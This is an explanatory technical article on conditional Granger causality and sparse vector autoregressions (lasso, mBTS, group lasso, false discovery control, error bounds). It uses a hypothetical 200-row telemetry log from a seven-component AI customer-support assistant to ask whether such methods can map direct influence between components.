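# Conditional Granger causality on sparse vector autoregressions: can it find direct influence between the components of a deployed AI system from short logs?

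## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Conditional Granger causality is a statistical criterion for directed influence between time series. Series X meets it with respect to series Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y even when the forecast already uses the past of every other measured series, including Y. Neuroscientists, climate researchers and engineers have adopted the idea from econometrics. They usually apply it with a vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model that predicts each series from past values of all the series. In a sparse VAR, a selection method sets most of the coefficients to zero, which keeps the model usable when there are many series and the record is short.

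Deployed AI systems are a natural place to try Granger methods. A deployed assistant or agent is usually made up of several programs, one of which is a language model. Its operators have measurements from every part but often no reliable map of which parts affect which. If the safety filter starts blocking more replies, the cause may be several steps upstream. Granger methods need only passively recorded data, so nobody has to intervene in the live system.

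An arrow in the resulting map may mean that the past of one component helps to predict another. It may also mean that changing the first component would change the second, which an engineer needs to know before replacing a component. The word "causality" in the method's name makes it easy to mistake the first claim for the second, and the evidence for each has to be weighed separately.

### A customer-support assistant and its log

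Suppose a customer-support assistant has seven components. A router sorts incoming requests by type, a retriever fetches passages from the help pages, and a reranker orders them by relevance. A language model writes the reply and a safety filter screens it. A tool server performs actions such as looking up an order, and a memory store holds what the customer wrote earlier. Recording two or three metrics for most components, such as latency, error rate or calls per minute, gives K = 20 time series. An engineer exports one row per minute for N = 200 rows, which covers three hours and twenty minutes. User request volume is a shared input, because a rush of customers means more work for every component. It may be one of the twenty series, but if the engineer left it out, it is a hidden input.

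Records like this come from telemetry, the data that running software emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open project for instrumenting software, distinguishes metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numeric data aggregated over a period of time, such as a service's error rate or request rate. A log is a timestamped message from a component, and it need not belong to a particular request. A trace records the path of a single request through the system. It consists of spans, each covering one unit of work, such as a database query. By these definitions the assistant's twenty series are metrics, though most engineers would also call the whole table a log.

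The one-minute rows are realistic, because OpenTelemetry's C++ library exports metrics every 60,000 milliseconds by default, according to the source file *Program Listing for File periodic_exporting_metric_reader_options.h*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* also define AI-specific series, including the duration of a model call and the time a model server takes to produce its first token, or fragment of text. The project has also drafted *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which standardise how a trace records a model call, though their status is still "Development". Where traces exist, they show which component called which, but not whether a slower or worse retriever changes what the model does.

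### Vector autoregressions

A VAR has one equation per series. For series j, with a maximum lag of p rows, it reads

X_j(t) = Σ_k Σ_l a_jk(l) · X_k(t − l) + u_j(t)

where k runs over all K series and the lag l runs from 1 to p. X_j(t) is the value of series j in row t. The coefficient a_jk(l) is the amount by which the forecast of series j rises if series k was one unit higher l rows earlier and every other past value stayed the same. The last term, u_j(t), is the forecast error, the part of the series that the past of the log does not account for.

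Suppose series j is the model's latency and series k is the number of passages the retriever returns. If the coefficients from k to j are zero at every lag, past passage counts do not improve a forecast of latency that already uses the past values of the other nineteen series. If any of those coefficients is nonzero, past passage counts do improve the forecast. In a correctly specified VAR, finding Granger-causal arrows therefore means finding nonzero coefficients.

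### Pairwise and conditional Granger causality

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined causality by whether one series helps forecast another. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step. Y causes X if the best forecast of X from U has a smaller error variance than the best forecast from U without Y's past. Granger admitted that nobody can use U, and he replaced it with a chosen set of series. Causality in his sense therefore depends on that set, and the same two series may pass the test in one log and fail it in another that records different series alongside them.

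The pairwise version uses the smallest possible set, the two series themselves. An analyst predicts Y from its own past, predicts it again from its own past and X's, and compares the errors. The conditional version keeps the past of all the other measured series in both forecasts. The usual measure of the difference goes back to the econometrician John Geweke. Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis (2015), in *Granger Causality in Multi-variate Time Series*, call it the conditional Granger causality index:

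index(X → Y) = ln(restricted variance / unrestricted variance)

The restricted variance is the error variance of the model that predicts Y without X's past, and the unrestricted variance is the error variance of the model that includes it. The index is the natural log of the ratio of the restricted variance to the unrestricted variance. If X's past doesn't improve the prediction, the ratio is 1 and the index is 0. If including X's past cuts the error variance from 0.13 to 0.09, the index is ln(0.13/0.09), or about 0.37.

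A chain of three components is enough to show why the choice of version matters. Chen, Bressler and Ding (2006), in *Frequency decomposition of conditional Granger causality*, simulated such a chain, and their equations fit the assistant if one reads the three series as backlogs of work at the router, the retriever and the model, each measured as a deviation from its usual level:

router(t) = ξ(t)

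retriever(t) = router(t − 1) + η(t)

model(t) = 0.5 · model(t − 1) + retriever(t − 1) + ε(t)

The Greek letters are independent random shocks with variances of 1, 0.04 and 0.09. The router has no term in the model's equation, so it affects the model only through the retriever. But the retriever's backlog one minute ago is the router's backlog two minutes ago plus a shock, and substituting that into the last line gives

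model(t) = 0.5 · model(t − 1) + router(t − 2) + η(t − 1) + ε(t)

A forecaster with only the model's own past is left with an error variance of 1 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 1.13. Add the router's past and the variance drops to 0.13. The pairwise index is ln(1.13/0.13), about 2.16, and the pairwise test draws a strong arrow from router to model. Now let the forecaster have the retriever's past as well. Only ε remains, with a variance of 0.09, and it remains 0.09 whether or not the router's past is in the model. The conditional index is 0 and the arrow disappears. With unlimited data, the same arithmetic gives these values for the three forward arrows:

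| Arrow | Pairwise index | Conditional index |
|---|---|---|
| router → retriever | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| retriever → model | 2.53 | 0.37 |
| router → model | 2.16 | 0 |

In the middle row, the arrow from retriever to model is real, but conditioning shrinks its index by a factor of nearly seven because the router's past already contains most of the predictive information in the retriever's past. The conditional test removes the false arrow but also makes the signal on a true one much weaker. This loss matters with 200 rows of data, though it would hardly matter with unlimited data.

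Chen and colleagues also simulated a system without a chain, in which one series drives a second after one time step and a third after two. The pairwise test drew an arrow from the second series to the third, giving essentially the same result as for the chain. The conditional test removed the false arrow in both systems. *Graph Topological Aspects of Granger Causal Network Learning* (2019) gives the general result that a pairwise arrow from X to Y implies only that X is upstream of Y or that some third series is upstream of both. Longer chains produce more such arrows. *Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks* (2014) simulated ten nonlinear series, each driven by the one before it. The conditional analysis found exactly the nine true links, while the pairwise analysis added indirect ones.

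Electrode recordings from a macaque's cortex provide some support beyond simulation. Chen and colleagues found a pairwise arrow from the primary somatosensory area to area 7a, but it lost significance once they conditioned on the neighbouring area 7b. This fits the anatomy, since 7a is connected to 7b but not directly to the somatosensory area. Conditioning also shrank an arrow from the somatosensory area to the motor cortex, but that arrow stayed well above the significance threshold.

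All these arrows run between series, but an operator asks about components, each of which may have several series. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026), a tutorial on Granger methods and their limits, describes a block version of the test for this case. The analyst removes the past of a whole group of series at once, such as everything logged about the retriever, and checks whether the forecasts of another group get worse.

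### Predictive edges and direct influence

A predictive edge is an arrow that an analyst draws from X to Y when a conditional Granger test indicates that X's past helps predict Y. Direct influence means that intervening to change X would change Y even if every other measured component were held fixed. Elvira describes Granger causality as a "predictive notion of directed influence" that neither requires nor directly implies that X causes Y in the interventional sense. Geweke used more cautious terms than Granger, writing of "linear dependence" and "feedback".

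Prediction and influence can each occur without the other. Granger gave an example of prediction without influence. Suppose X follows a fluctuating quantity A with a delay of one step, and Y is a noisy reading of A. If the log contains X and Y but not A, Y's past improves the forecast of X, so Y counts as a cause of X. In the assistant, A might be the load on a shared processor, X the model's latency and Y the temperature of the server rack. The temperature would predict the latency quite well, but cooling the rack by a few degrees would not reduce the latency.

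It is just as easy to construct cases where one series influences another without helping to predict it, and these may be the bigger problem for AI systems. Granger noted that, under his definition, a series predicted perfectly by its own past cannot count as a cause of anything else. One example is a safety filter's blocking threshold that stays constant for all 200 minutes. Changing the threshold would immediately alter the filter's behaviour, but the log can't show this because the threshold never varies. The same is true of a system prompt, model version or routing rule that nobody edited during the recording.

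Whether an influence appears direct also depends on which components the log records. If the engineer forgot to record the reranker, which sits between the retriever and the model, the conditional test draws an arrow straight from retriever to model. Elvira distinguishes this hidden mediator from a hidden common cause. When a mediator is missing, the effect is real and intervening on the retriever would change the model; the only mistake is reading the arrow as an unbroken link. If the missing component is instead a common cause, intervening on one end of the arrow does nothing to the other. More data fixes neither problem. In Elvira's simulation of a five-part chain with the middle part unobserved, the test statistic for the arrow that skips the missing part grew from 19.1 with 2,000 rows to 799.8 with 50,000.

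One component can affect another even when no arrow joins them. In the chain above, the router has a conditional index of 0 towards the model, yet a broken router would certainly disturb the model two minutes later. Dufour and Taamouti (2009) point out that the standard measures cover only a forecast one step ahead and so miss indirect causality, and they extend the measures to longer horizons. An operator who wants to know everything that a faulty router will disturb therefore cannot rule out a component just because no arrow runs to it from the router.

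Drawing conclusions about interventions from a fitted VAR requires assuming that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which someone could replace without changing how the others work. This assumption is fairly plausible for separate programs that exchange messages, more so than for brain regions or national economies. It is less plausible when two components share a processor or when an automatic scaler moves capacity from one to the other. One cannot tell from the log which of these situations holds.

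### What the test assumes

Even as a statement about prediction, an edge from a VAR depends on conditions that Elvira sets out and describes as often violated in practice. Applied to the assistant, they are:

- The dynamics are stable. Shocks die away, and the size of the forecast errors does not drift over the recording. A new model version released halfway through would break this.
- The maximum lag is adequate. If the memory store affects replies ten minutes later and the model reaches back four, the leftover effect can distort the coefficients that remain.
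- The log contains every relevant driver, request volume included.
- The series are free of measurement noise, averaging over time and coarse sampling.

Ordinary monitoring data violate the last condition because a metric is by definition an aggregate over a period. The harm this does varies. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) proved that noise can induce spurious Granger causality, but also that a small ratio of noise to signal produces only a small distortion. Coarse sampling is probably the more serious problem for the assistant. A request passes from router to model in seconds, so cause and effect usually land in the same one-minute row, and a regression that uses only past rows cannot show which came first. Only slow influence remains visible at this resolution, such as a backlog that takes several minutes to clear.

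### Why two hundred rows are few

With a maximum lag of 4, each equation for the assistant has 20 × 4 = 80 coefficients, and the twenty equations together have 1,600. The first four rows lack a complete past and serve only as inputs, which leaves 196 usable rows, or about 2.5 per coefficient in each equation. A pairwise model at the same lag has 8 coefficients per equation and nearly 25 rows for each. At a maximum lag of 10, each equation has 200 coefficients but only 190 usable rows, so ordinary least squares no longer has a unique solution.

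Well before that point the estimates become unreliable. Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis warn that the index cannot be trusted when the number of coefficients per equation is large compared with the number of rows. One reason is that a fitted index is almost never exactly zero, since four extra coefficients always fit a little noise. In the full model for the assistant, a pair with no influence between them would still have an average index of roughly 0.03, so a true but weak edge may be hard to detect. The analyst must also test 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. With a 5 per cent risk of error on each test, about 19 false edges would appear even if no series influenced any other.

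When the true edges are known, three measures describe how accurately a method identifies them. Sensitivity is the share of true edges that it finds. Specificity is the share of absent edges that it leaves out. Precision is the share of its reported edges that are true.

A test can have high specificity but poor precision in a sparse network, because nearly all pairs have no link between them. Marinazzo, Pellicoro and Stramaglia (2011), in *Causal information approach to partial conditioning in multivariate data sets*, simulated 16 series connected as a branching tree and recorded 100 rows. The pairwise test had a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent. But such a tree has 15 links and 225 absent ones, so the test would report 18 false links along with the 15 true ones, a precision of about 45 per cent. Conditioning on all the other series did not solve the problem,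 because with so few rows it made sensitivity rather low.

Conditioning on only the handful of series most informative about the suspected driver worked better. It removed the indirect arrows and kept most of the true ones, though the researchers expected this only where the real connections are sparse. A sparse VAR similarly assumes that each series depends on only a few of the eighty available past values. Methods for finding those few include the lasso, a penalised regression, and modified backward-in-time selection (mBTS), which tries recent lags first.

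## How sparse models choose past values and test an edge

The eighty candidate past values in one of the assistant's equations have about 10^24 subsets, too many to try, so every practical method for fitting a sparse VAR takes a shortcut. The methods select past values for one target series at a time. The analyst then tests the edges that remain possible after selection to decide which to report.

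Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis illustrate the main methods on a system of two series:

X1(t) = 0.4 · X1(t − 1) + u1(t)

X2(t) = 0.4 · X2(t − 1) − 0.3 · X1(t − 4) + u2(t)

With X2 as the target and a maximum lag of 4, there are eight candidate past values, and the correct ones are X2(t − 1) and X1(t − 4). X1 depends on its own past, so its more recent values resemble X1(t − 4), which makes the correct lag harder to identify.

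### The lasso

The lasso fits all the candidates at once but adds a penalty on the size of their coefficients. Sadhukhan, Wilms and colleagues (2025), in *Autotune*, write the objective for a VAR equation in a form equivalent to this one:

minimise (1/2n) · Σ_t [X_j(t) − Σ_k Σ_l a_jk(l) · X_k(t − l)]² + λ · Σ_k Σ_l |a_jk(l)|

Here n is the number of usable rows, which is 196 for the assistant. The first term is the usual squared forecast error. The second term is the sum of the absolute coefficients, multiplied by a penalty level λ that the analyst has to choose.

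The standard algorithm updates one coefficient at a time. It subtracts the other candidates' current contributions from the target, then computes the average product of the remainder and the candidate, which is scaled to a variance of 1. To get the new coefficient, it moves this average towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if it is already within λ of zero. With λ = 0.1, an average of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and an average of 0.08 becomes 0. The algorithm cycles through the candidates until the coefficients stop changing.

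The absolute value in the penalty produces the exact zeros. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, so shrinking a coefficient further reduces the penalty less and less as the coefficient approaches zero. Haufe, Nolte and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sparse Causal Discovery in Multivariate Time Series* that ridge coefficients are small but in general never exactly zero. If every nonzero coefficient counts as an arrow, a ridge fit therefore has an arrow between every pair of series.

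Two features of the lasso matter for monitoring data. First, its penalty depends on units. A coefficient on latency is a thousand times larger when the log records latency in seconds rather than milliseconds, so the lasso penalises it a thousand times as heavily. Analysts usually rescale all series first, but Kock, Pedersen and Sørensen (2024), in *Data-Driven Tuning Parameter Selection for High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, instead give each coefficient its own weight in the penalty. Second, the lasso tends to keep only one of several strongly correlated variables. If the retriever's latency and queue length rise and fall together, an edge may start from either one, and which one it starts from means little. The elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's, tends to keep such variables together. Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2019), in *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional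 VARs*, tried the elastic net in simulations and on financial data and got results much like the lasso's.

The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. An analyst who wants unshrunken estimates can refit the model by ordinary least squares using only the selected past values, a step called post-lasso.

In the two-series example, Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis use an equivalent form of the lasso that caps the sum of absolute coefficients. As they raise the cap, X2(t − 1) enters the model first, X1(t − 4) second and the six useless values later. They then apply a covariance test, which checks the values for significance, starting with the last to enter. The test removes the six useless values and leaves the correct pair.

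### Choosing the size of the penalty

A λ of zero gives the full VAR, and a large enough λ removes every edge. The most popular way to choose a λ in between is cross-validation, which means trying many values and keeping the one whose model best predicts rows left out of the fit. In a time series, the training rows have to come before the rows they predict. An engineer could follow the scheme Sadhukhan and colleagues describe by cutting the assistant's log into ten consecutive blocks, training on blocks 1 to 5 to predict block 6, then on blocks 1 to 6 to predict block 7, and so on. The first model would train on fewer than 100 rows.

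Cross-validation selects λ for good forecasts, which is not quite the same as selecting it to find the right edges. Hecq and colleagues note that it typically yields a small λ and so removes fewer variables. An unnecessary past value with a tiny coefficient hardly harms a forecast, but it may add a false edge.

Information criteria are much faster. They pick the λ that minimises

ln(mean squared error) + (C/n) · (number of nonzero coefficients)

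The constant C sets how much each extra coefficient has to improve the fit. It is 2 in the Akaike criterion (AIC) and ln(n) in the Bayesian criterion (BIC). The extended BIC adds a term that grows with the number of candidates, and in the version that Hecq and colleagues use, C is ln(n) + ln(Kp). To see what this means for the assistant, suppose that all eighty candidates are useless and unrelated to one another, and that someone adds each to a least-squares model separately. The normal approximation gives these figures for 196 rows:

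| Criterion | C | Distance from zero needed, in standard errors | Useless values expected to pass, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 1.4 | 13 |
| BIC | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Extended BIC | 9.7 | 3.1 | 0.15 |

Across twenty equations, even BIC would select more than thirty useless values. Sadhukhan and colleagues likewise warn that AIC and BIC perform poorly when there are many candidates. Hecq and colleagues find that information criteria and cross-validation tend to select too many variables for a least-squares refit when there are about as many candidates as rows. They therefore exclude any λ that would keep more variables than half the number of rows. For the assistant, this limit would matter at a maximum lag of 10, where it would allow at most 95 of the 200 candidates.

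Kock and colleagues compute the penalty from a formula. Earlier theory had shown that the lasso works for VARs if λ is suitably chosen, but the suitable value usually depended on unknown properties of the system, such as how strongly the series depend on their past. In the notation used here, their penalty level is

λ = 2 · 1.1 · √n · z

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability γ/(2K²p), and γ = 0.1/ln(max(n, Kp)). (Their λ is on a different scale from the one above, because they divide it by n in the objective.) The K²p in the formula is the total number of coefficients, 1,600 for the assistant. This makes the probability about 6 in a million and z about 4.38.

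The weight on each coefficient should reflect the size of the forecast errors, which are unknown until the model is fitted. The algorithm therefore computes initial weights from the target series, fits the lasso, recomputes the weights from the residuals and fits again. Kock and colleagues repeat the update 15 times.

If the candidates do not overlap, a past value stays in the assistant's model only when its least-squares coefficient is at least 4.8 standard errors from zero, more than twice the distance required under BIC. If the candidate and the forecast error also have the same standard deviation, the coefficient has to exceed about 0.34. This strict rule would let through very few useless values, but it could easily miss a real influence of moderate strength in a log of 200 rows.

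*Autotune* is a faster automatic method. A suitable λ depends on the variance of the noise, so Autotune estimates that variance and derives λ from it. The estimate requires only good predictions, which are easier to get than correct coefficients. For example, if two metrics are nearly identical, either will predict the target, even though it is hard to tell which one drives it. Autotune starts with the target's own variance as its noise estimate. After one pass through the coefficients, it ranks the candidates by importance and adds them in that order to a small least-squares model until an F-test shows no further improvement. The small model's error gives a new noise estimate and a new λ. Tuning stops when the set of candidates in the small model stops growing, usually after a few passes.

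In simulated VARs with up to 30 series and 100 or 200 rows, Sadhukhan and colleagues found it 60 to 175 times faster than time-series cross-validation and 30 to 80 times faster than Kock and colleagues' method. They acknowledge that the result still depends somewhat on the starting value, that accuracy drops when the signal is very strong, and that they have not fully analyzed convergence.

### Keeping or dropping a source as a whole

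An edge from retriever to model exists if the retriever's coefficient is nonzero at any lag. The plain lasso treats the four lags as unrelated candidates, so a useless source has four chances to get into the model. Haufe and colleagues note that it is prone to select a different set of interactions at each lag. They propose the group lasso, which replaces the sum of absolute values with a sum over sources:

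λ · Σ_k √(a_jk(1)² + … + a_jk(p)²)

Each square root is the length of the vector of one source's coefficients. The penalty acts on this length as the lasso penalty acts on a single coefficient, so it keeps or drops all of a source's lags together. Haufe and colleagues put the coefficients that link each series to its own past into one separate group.

In the two-series example, the group lasso would have to keep all four lags of X1 or none. If it kept them, it would estimate three coefficients for lags that have no effect. It is therefore better suited to an influence that spreads over several minutes than to one with a single sharp delay. *Discovering Graphical Granger Causality Using the Truncating Lasso Penalty* (2010) also objects that the group lasso averages a source's effect over the lags and so hides its sign. An operator could learn that the retriever's load affects the model's latency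 without learning whether higher load raises or lowers latency.

The groups can also consist of series. Basu, Shojaie and Michailidis (2012), in *Network Granger Causality with Inherent Grouping Structure*, developed a group lasso for networks whose nodes fall into known groups, and a thresholded variant for cases where some of the groups are wrong. For the assistant, an engineer could group the retriever's latency, error rate and call count, which would bring the analysis closer to testing influence between components.

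The hierarchical penalties in *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression* (2014) put lags in nested groups, so setting one lag's coefficients to zero forces those at longer lags to zero as well. This favours models with short maximum lags. *Neural Granger Causality* (2018) describes a penalty of this type that selects the lag of each interaction automatically. Hecq and colleagues recommend such penalties for choosing the maximum lag because the ordinary lasso occasionally selects a spurious long one.

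### Modified backward-in-time selection

Modified backward-in-time selection (mBTS) builds the model from nothing, and it builds the preference for recent values into the order of the search. For one target series, it works as follows:

1. Start with a model that contains no past values, and record its BIC.
2. For each of the K series, take the most recent lag not yet tried. In the first round these are the K values at lag 1. Fit K models, each of which adds one of these candidates to the values already selected.
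3. If the best of these models has a lower BIC than the current one, keep its candidate. The next candidate from that series is one lag further back, while the other series keep their current candidates.
4. If no candidate lowers the BIC, discard them all and move every series one lag further back.
5. Stop when every series has reached the maximum lag.

Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis argue that recent values usually explain more than distant ones. A distant value should therefore enter the model only if it adds information that the recent values do not contain.

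In the example, mBTS selects X2(t − 1) first. It then finds nothing useful in X1(t − 1) or X1(t − 2), adds X1(t − 3), and then adds X1(t − 4). The model ends up with both true values, X2(t − 1) and X1(t − 4), and a superfluous one, X1(t − 3). mBTS added X1(t − 3) because it was the best available substitute for X1(t − 4), which mBTS had not yet tried. mBTS never removes a value, so X1(t − 3) stays in the model even though it has no further use once X1(t − 4) is added.

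If both noise terms have a variance of 1, adding X1(t − 3) cuts the forecast error variance by 1.5 per cent, and adding X1(t − 4) afterwards cuts it by another 8 per cent. With 196 rows, BIC adds a value only if it cuts the variance by about 2.7 per cent, so X1(t − 3) is included only if its cut in the sample happens to be larger than expected. More data makes this mistake more likely, because with 500 rows the required cut is about 1.2 per cent and X1(t − 3) will usually be included.

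The extra lag does not create a false edge, because edges run between series and X1 really does influence X2. It adds one coefficient and blurs the estimate of the delay. A substitute from another series would be worse. Suppose a third series follows X1 with a delay of three steps. Its value at t − 1 resembles X1(t − 4), and mBTS would try it in the first round. It could enter the model and stay there, and then only the later test could prevent a false edge from the third series to X2.

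The original version of backward-in-time selection (BTS) kept every lag of a series up to the longest one selected. In the example, the original version also includes X1(t − 1) and X1(t − 2), for five values in all. Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis changed this because unnecessary lags of one series can keep useful lags of another from being selected.

### Top-down and bottom-up selection

The name "backward-in-time selection" is easy to confuse with "backward elimination", the textbook name for the top-down strategy. mBTS works backward in time, adding values to the model starting with the most recent lags. Backward elimination instead shrinks the model, starting with every candidate and removing them one by one.

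Top-down elimination tests each value in turn and drops it if that lowers the BIC. Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis try two orders. One goes lag by lag, testing all series at the longest lag before moving to the next, and the other goes series by series, testing all lags of each. In the example, the lag-by-lag order removes X2(t − 4), keeps X1(t − 4), then removes everything else except X2(t − 1). This is the right answer. The method rejects the substitute X1(t − 3) because X1(t − 4) is already in the model when X1(t − 3) is tested, so dropping X1(t − 3) lowers the BIC.

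Top-down elimination must first fit the full model, which causes problems in a short log. mBTS avoids them because it starts with an empty model and can run even when there are more series than rows.

Bottom-up selection also begins with an empty model but handles one series at a time. It uses BIC to choose how many lags of the first series to include, then how many lags of the second to add, and so on. A top-down pass then removes unneeded lags. In the example, bottom-up selection first takes four lags of X1 and one of X2, and the top-down pass removes the three useless lags. The order of the series is arbitrary, but Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis found signs in their simulations that it affects the result. An engineer who sorts the columns of the assistant's log differently may therefore get a different map.

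| Method | Past values kept for X2 |
|---|---|
| Lasso with covariance test | X2(t − 1), X1(t − 4) |
| mBTS | X2(t − 1), X1(t − 3), X1(t − 4) |
| Original BTS | X2(t − 1), X1(t − 1) to X1(t − 4) |
| Top-down | X2(t − 1), X1(t − 4) |
| Bottom-up, then top-down | X2(t − 1), X1(t − 4) |

All five methods lead to the correct edge from X1 to X2. The table shows how the methods work, but it isn't a general ranking. In larger simulated systems, mBTS often does better than the methods that beat it here.

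### From selected values to a tested edge

Some analysts stop here and draw an arrow wherever a coefficient is nonzero, which Elvira describes as the usual practice with penalised estimators. Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis go on to compute the conditional Granger causality index and test it.

If the selected model for the target contains no lag of the source, the index is zero and there is no edge. Otherwise the analyst removes all the source's selected lags, refits the remaining values by least squares, and computes the index from the two error variances. The F statistic for the edge is

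F = [(SSE_R − SSE_U)/s] / [SSE_U/(N − c − P)]

SSE_U is the sum of squared errors of the selected model, and SSE_R is the sum for the model without the source. The number of lags removed is s, the longest lag in the model is c, and the number of its coefficients is P. These values make the degrees of freedom match the selected model. In a full VAR, s and c would both be p, and P would be Kp.

The adjustment makes a large difference. In the two-series example with unit noise variances, removing X1 raises the error variance by 10.5 per cent in theory, which gives an index of 0.10. If a 200-row log shows exactly this increase, the mBTS model, with two lags removed and three coefficients in all, gives an F of about 10.2 and a p-value of about 0.00006. For the same increase, a full model of twenty series, with four lags removed and eighty coefficients, gives an F of about 3.1 and a p-value of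 about 0.02. Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis therefore warn that index values for different targets are not strictly comparable, though the differences in the significance threshold were small in their simulations.

The method does not select past values again after removing the source. Doing so would take 19 more runs of mBTS for each target in the assistant, and the new model might contain values that the old one lacks, in which case the F statistic would not apply. But skipping the second selection can exaggerate an edge. If the log contains two nearly identical retriever metrics, mBTS may keep only one. Removing that one makes the forecast much worse, although the other could have taken its place. In a full model, both metrics would have an index near zero, because each makes the other redundant. The selected model has an edge from one of them, which is arguably more useful to an operator but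 does not quite meet the definition of conditional Granger causality.

The F-test also assumes independent, normally distributed errors with constant variance, and it doesn't account for the lags having been chosen from the same rows, which can make p-values too small. *Evaluation of Granger Causality Measures for Constructing Networks from Multivariate Time Series* (Siggiridou, Koutlis and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with a randomisation test. The test cuts the source series at a random row and swaps the two pieces, which preserves almost all of the series' internal dynamics but breaks its alignment with the target. It computes the index for many such copies, and the edge counts as significant if the original index is larger than nearly all of the indices from the copies.

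Hecq and colleagues address the selection problem by running the lasso once for the target and once for each lag of the source, choosing each time from the past values of every series except the source. They then regress the target on every value selected in any run, together with the source's own lags, and test those lags jointly. Omitting a past value distorts this test only if the value helps to predict the target and is also related to the source. Such a value is left out only if the lasso misses it both in the run for the target and in the runs for the source's lags. For one pair of series in the assistant, this takes five lasso runs.

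Another method, PCMCI, replaces the regression penalty with independence tests. As Elvira explains, it first narrows the candidates for each series to a small set of likely parents, then tests each possible link while conditioning on the parents of both the target and the source. Including the source's parents helps when the series depend strongly on their own past, because that dependence would otherwise inflate the test statistics.

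### Correcting for 380 tests

Without correction, 380 tests at the 0.05 level would produce about 19 false edges by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 380 and accepts only edges with p-values below 0.00013. This limits the probability of even one false edge, but it discards many true ones.

Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those reported. If the p-values are valid, a rate of 5 per cent means that precision averages at least 95 per cent. The analyst sorts the 380 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k · 0.05/380, and assigns an edge to each of the first k pairs. The limit is 0.00013 for the smallest p-value, 0.0013 for the tenth and 0.0039 for the thirtieth, so somewhat weaker edges can also pass when a log has many clear ones. The p-value of 0.00006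 from the mBTS model would pass in any case, but the 0.02 from the full model would pass only if at least 150 or so pairs did.

The multiple-testing correction has to count all 380 pairs, including those that selection has already ruled out. A single useless lag gets past BIC only if its estimate is at least 2.3 standard errors from zero, so its p-value is already below about 0.02. Correcting only for the thirty or forty pairs still in the model would treat them as if they hadn't been selected using the same data.

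Uematsu and Yamagata (2023), in *Discovering the Network Granger Causality in Large Vector Autoregressive Models*, control false discoveries without selecting a model first. They fit the lasso and then correct each coefficient for the bias from shrinkage, which gives it an approximately normal distribution and its own t-statistic. For any threshold, the normal distribution can be used to estimate how many coefficients with a true value of zero would have t-statistics larger than the threshold in absolute value. With the assistant's 1,600 coefficients and a threshold of 3, that number is about 4.3. If 50 coefficients pass the threshold, the estimated share of false ones is 8.6 per cent. The procedure uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share within the chosen rate. It also counts coefficients with the wrong sign as false, so an operator gets some assurance about whether an influence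 raises or lowers the target.

This guarantee holds only if most of the test statistics are nearly uncorrelated, which is doubtful for metrics that all respond to request volume. Uematsu and Yamagata offer a version that remains valid under any pattern of correlation. It turns each t-statistic into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. If there is no effect, an e-value of 100 or more has a probability of at most 1 in 100, whatever the results of the other tests, so the e-value's reciprocal can serve as a p-value in the usual procedure. This version finds fewer edges, and Uematsu and Yamagata recommend it for cautious analyses.

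### Computing cost

For a log as small as the assistant's, computing time hardly restricts the choice of method. On a dual-core desktop computer, Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis processed 20 series and 500 rows with a maximum lag of 5 in 2.6 seconds with mBTS and 83 seconds with the lasso and its covariance test. The test took 82 of those 83 seconds. The lasso itself took 1.2 seconds, less than mBTS, although they describe the lasso as slow. Top-down and bottom-up selection were more than five times faster than mBTS.

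Computing time matters more when the analyst has to repeat the selection many times. With 100 swapped copies, the randomisation test cannot produce a p-value below about 0.007, and reaching the strictest limit of 0.00013 takes about 5,100 copies per pair. At the speed measured for mBTS, rerunning the selection for all 380 pairs would have taken that desktop almost three days.

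## What the mathematics guarantees, and for how much data

A desktop computer can fit a sparse VAR to the assistant's log in seconds, but 196 usable rows may be too few to fit it well. Statisticians have proved how the lasso's errors depend on the length of the log, the number of series and the strength of the influences.

### How large the errors can be

Basu and Michailidis (2013), in *Regularized estimation in sparse high-dimensional time series models*, proved that the lasso can estimate any stable VAR with normally distributed shocks, provided that few of the true coefficients are nonzero and the log is long enough. Their bound covers all the equations together. Das and Babadi (2021), in *Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Robust Identification of Granger Causality via the LASSO*, adapt it to a single equation. With many series, it has the form

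√( Σ_k Σ_l [â_jk(l) − a_jk(l)]² ) ≤ C · √( s · ln(Kp) / n )

The left side is the total error, which combines the gaps between the estimated coefficients â and the true ones a. On the right, s is the number of nonzero true coefficients in the equation, Kp is the number of candidates, n is the number of usable rows, and C is a constant that depends on the system. The bound holds with high probability.

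Suppose that each of the assistant's metrics depends on six past values, so s = 6. With Kp = 80 and n = 196, the square root on the right is about 0.37. The influences an operator hopes to find might have coefficients of 0.3 to 0.5. If the error were spread evenly over the six true coefficients, each estimate would be off by about 0.15. But the bound also allows the whole error to fall on one coefficient, which would be enough to reduce the estimate of a true 0.3 to zero. These figures leave out C, so they show only an order of magnitude and do not predict the error in any particular log.

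The formula is more useful for comparing designs:

| Case | √(s · ln(Kp) / n) |
|---|---|
| The assistant's log | 0.37 |
| Maximum lag of 10 instead of 4 | 0.41 |
| 200 series instead of 20 | 0.45 |
| 12 true coefficients per equation instead of 6 | 0.52 |
| 800 rows instead of 200 | 0.18 |

Extra series and lags raise the error bound only slightly, because it depends on their number through a logarithm. An engineer who is unsure whether a metric matters can therefore usually record it without losing much accuracy. Adding rows reduces the error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many.

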